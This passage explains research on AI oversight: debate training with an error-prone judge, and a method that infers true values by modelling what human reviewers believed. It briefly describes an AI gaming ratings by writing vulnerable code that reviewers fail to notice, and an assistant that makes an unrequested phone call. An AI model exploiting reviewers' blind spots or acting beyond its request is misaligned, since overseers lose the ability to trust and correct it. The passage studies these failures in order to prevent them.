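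In standard online learning, the learner guesses the answer to each question and then sees a label, and k of the labels are wrong. The best methods make about k mistakes plus a term that grows with √(k × L) + L, where L is the number of mistakes the learner could be forced to make with perfect labels. When there are many wrong labels, each adds about one mistake. For example, if the question is always the same, a learner that follows the majority will answer correctly after seeing eleven right labels and ten wrong ones.

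A "no" from the debate judge is more ambiguous than a label. It can mean that the answer is "no", that the debaters haven't found the decisive argument, or that they found it and the judge missed it. One wrong verdict can therefore undo the result of a whole search, so the learner's error rate may never approach the judge's, although it does in standard online learning as the number of rounds grows.

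The example works only if the judge's errors fall in the worst possible place. If the judge instead missed the decisive argument at random one time in ten, the debaters could try every argument three times and overlook the decisive one only once in a thousand searches.

Errors at random times can still be very harmful if they always favour the wrong answer. In another of the paper's examples, every round brings a new question, but the right answer is the same each time. The debaters have four possible pairs of arguments. Three lead the judge to the right answer and one to the wrong answer, but the debaters can't tell which is which. Without such errors, they can choose arguments at random and propose the answer that has won most often, and they make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however many rounds there are.

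Suppose instead that in a random third of rounds the judge rules for the wrong answer whatever the debaters argue. A verdict is then right with probability 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/2. The verdicts therefore carry no information about the answer, and no strategy does better than guessing, which leaves the debaters wrong in half the rounds.

Lechner and colleagues also give a method that limits the damage from k wrong verdicts. It runs 4k copies of the learner and proposes the answer that most of them favour. It then uses the arguments of one copy chosen at random and shows the verdict to that copy alone. Each wrong verdict can mislead only one copy, so at least 3k copies stay clean. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong and at least k of those are clean, so the verdict has at least a one-in-four chance of going to a clean copy that has just made a mistake. Each clean copy makes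 at most d such mistakes, so the majority makes at most 4 × 4k × d = 16kd mistakes on average. This matches the worst case apart from the constant, so no method can avoid the multiplication by d on every problem.

#### Winning without learning

Even a judge who never errs can fail to correct a debater. Suppose there is one question and two possible opening arguments. The first makes the judge rule for the right answer whatever the opponent says, while with the second the ruling depends on the opponent's reply. A proponent that starts with the wrong answer and the second opening will win if the opponent's reply favours it. It then has no reason to change, so it can repeat the mistake forever.

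An opponent that replies this way is still optimal by the usual standard, which counts the rounds it loses in the worst case, because in that case the proponent always has the decisive opening and every opponent loses every round. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring the opponent only on rounds it could have won. In this example, that reduces the expected number of mistakes from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

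All these problems are artificial, and nobody knows what d would be for a real task such as judging code. A developer training real debaters could also check some answers directly, which the theory doesn't allow. The results are mainly a reason not to assume that a judge with a 1% error rate will produce debaters with a 1% error rate.

### Modelling what the overseer believed

More labels don't correct a systematic error, but a developer who knows about the error may be able to compensate for it. In the robot example, Lang and Forré would treat the approval as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. If the evaluator believed the hand was grasping the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, and training can reward real grasps.

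Their theory assumes that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works or contains a security flaw. Each feature has a weight that reflects how much the person likes or dislikes it:

rating = sum of (strength the person believes each feature has) × (its weight)

true value = sum of (strength each feature really has) × (its weight)

If the developer knows both the real features and the ones the overseer believes are present, they can infer the weights from the ratings and use them to calculate the true value. A simplified version of their example about code gives working a weight of 3 and a vulnerability a weight of −5.

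| Program | What it is | What the reviewer believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, safe | Works, safe | 3 |
| B | Works, vulnerable | Works, safe | 3 |
| C | Works, vulnerable | Works, vulnerable | −2 |

A learner that treats the ratings as accurate averages the vulnerable programs' ratings of 3 and −2 to get 0.5, so it learns a penalty of 2.5 points per vulnerability, half the true penalty. In general, the learned penalty is the true penalty multiplied by the share of vulnerabilities that the reviewer notices. If reviewers noticed 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the learned penalty would be only 0.7 points. If leaving out a safety check also made a program look simpler, and reviewers gave one extra point for simplicity, the model would get higher ratings on average by writing vulnerable code.

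A learner that knows what the reviewer believed treats the rating of B as evidence about safe programs and the rating of C as evidence about vulnerable ones. It infers the true penalty of 5 and values B at −2, although the reviewer rated it 3.

#### When this works

The method needs enough variety in the reviewer's beliefs. If the reviewer saw only A and B, they would never believe that a vulnerability was present, so any penalty or bonus for one would fit the ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the reviewer has believed to be present. The beliefs don't have to be correct, since a reviewer who marks down a safe program because they wrongly think it is vulnerable reveals the penalty just as well.

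Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. In another of their examples, a hand presses a button in a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid from one side, so mirror-image positions look the same. Ratings alone can't rule out that the evaluator would like a press in one position and dislike a press in the mirror-image position. If the developer assumes that the orientation of the scene doesn't matter, that rules out this possibility, and the ratings determine the values.

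The hardest requirement is knowing what people believe. Lang and Forré show that the developer's model of those beliefs doesn't have to be exact. It is enough that the model can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model could, and that under it the ratings leave no ambiguity about the true values. A more flexible model is more likely to meet the first condition but less likely to meet the second, because it leaves more possibilities open. Lang and Forré suggest building the model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, because its internal representations may already contain the concepts that people use. This proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it experimentally.

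The theory also assumes that the developer knows every rating with no random error, and that features add up as shown above. Real ratings are noisy, so a developer would need repeated ratings as well as a model of beliefs.

Ratings alone can't show whether a reviewer missed something or didn't mind it. Most of Yan's participants, for example, approved the unrequested phone call to the airport, probably because they didn't mind it. A developer who assumed they had overlooked the call would train the assistant against their preference. A developer who assumed that reviewers didn't mind a security flaw, when they had in fact missed it, would teach the assistant that people accept such flaws. To avoid both errors, the developer needs separate evidence of what reviewers believed, for example from asking them to describe what the assistant did before they give a rating.
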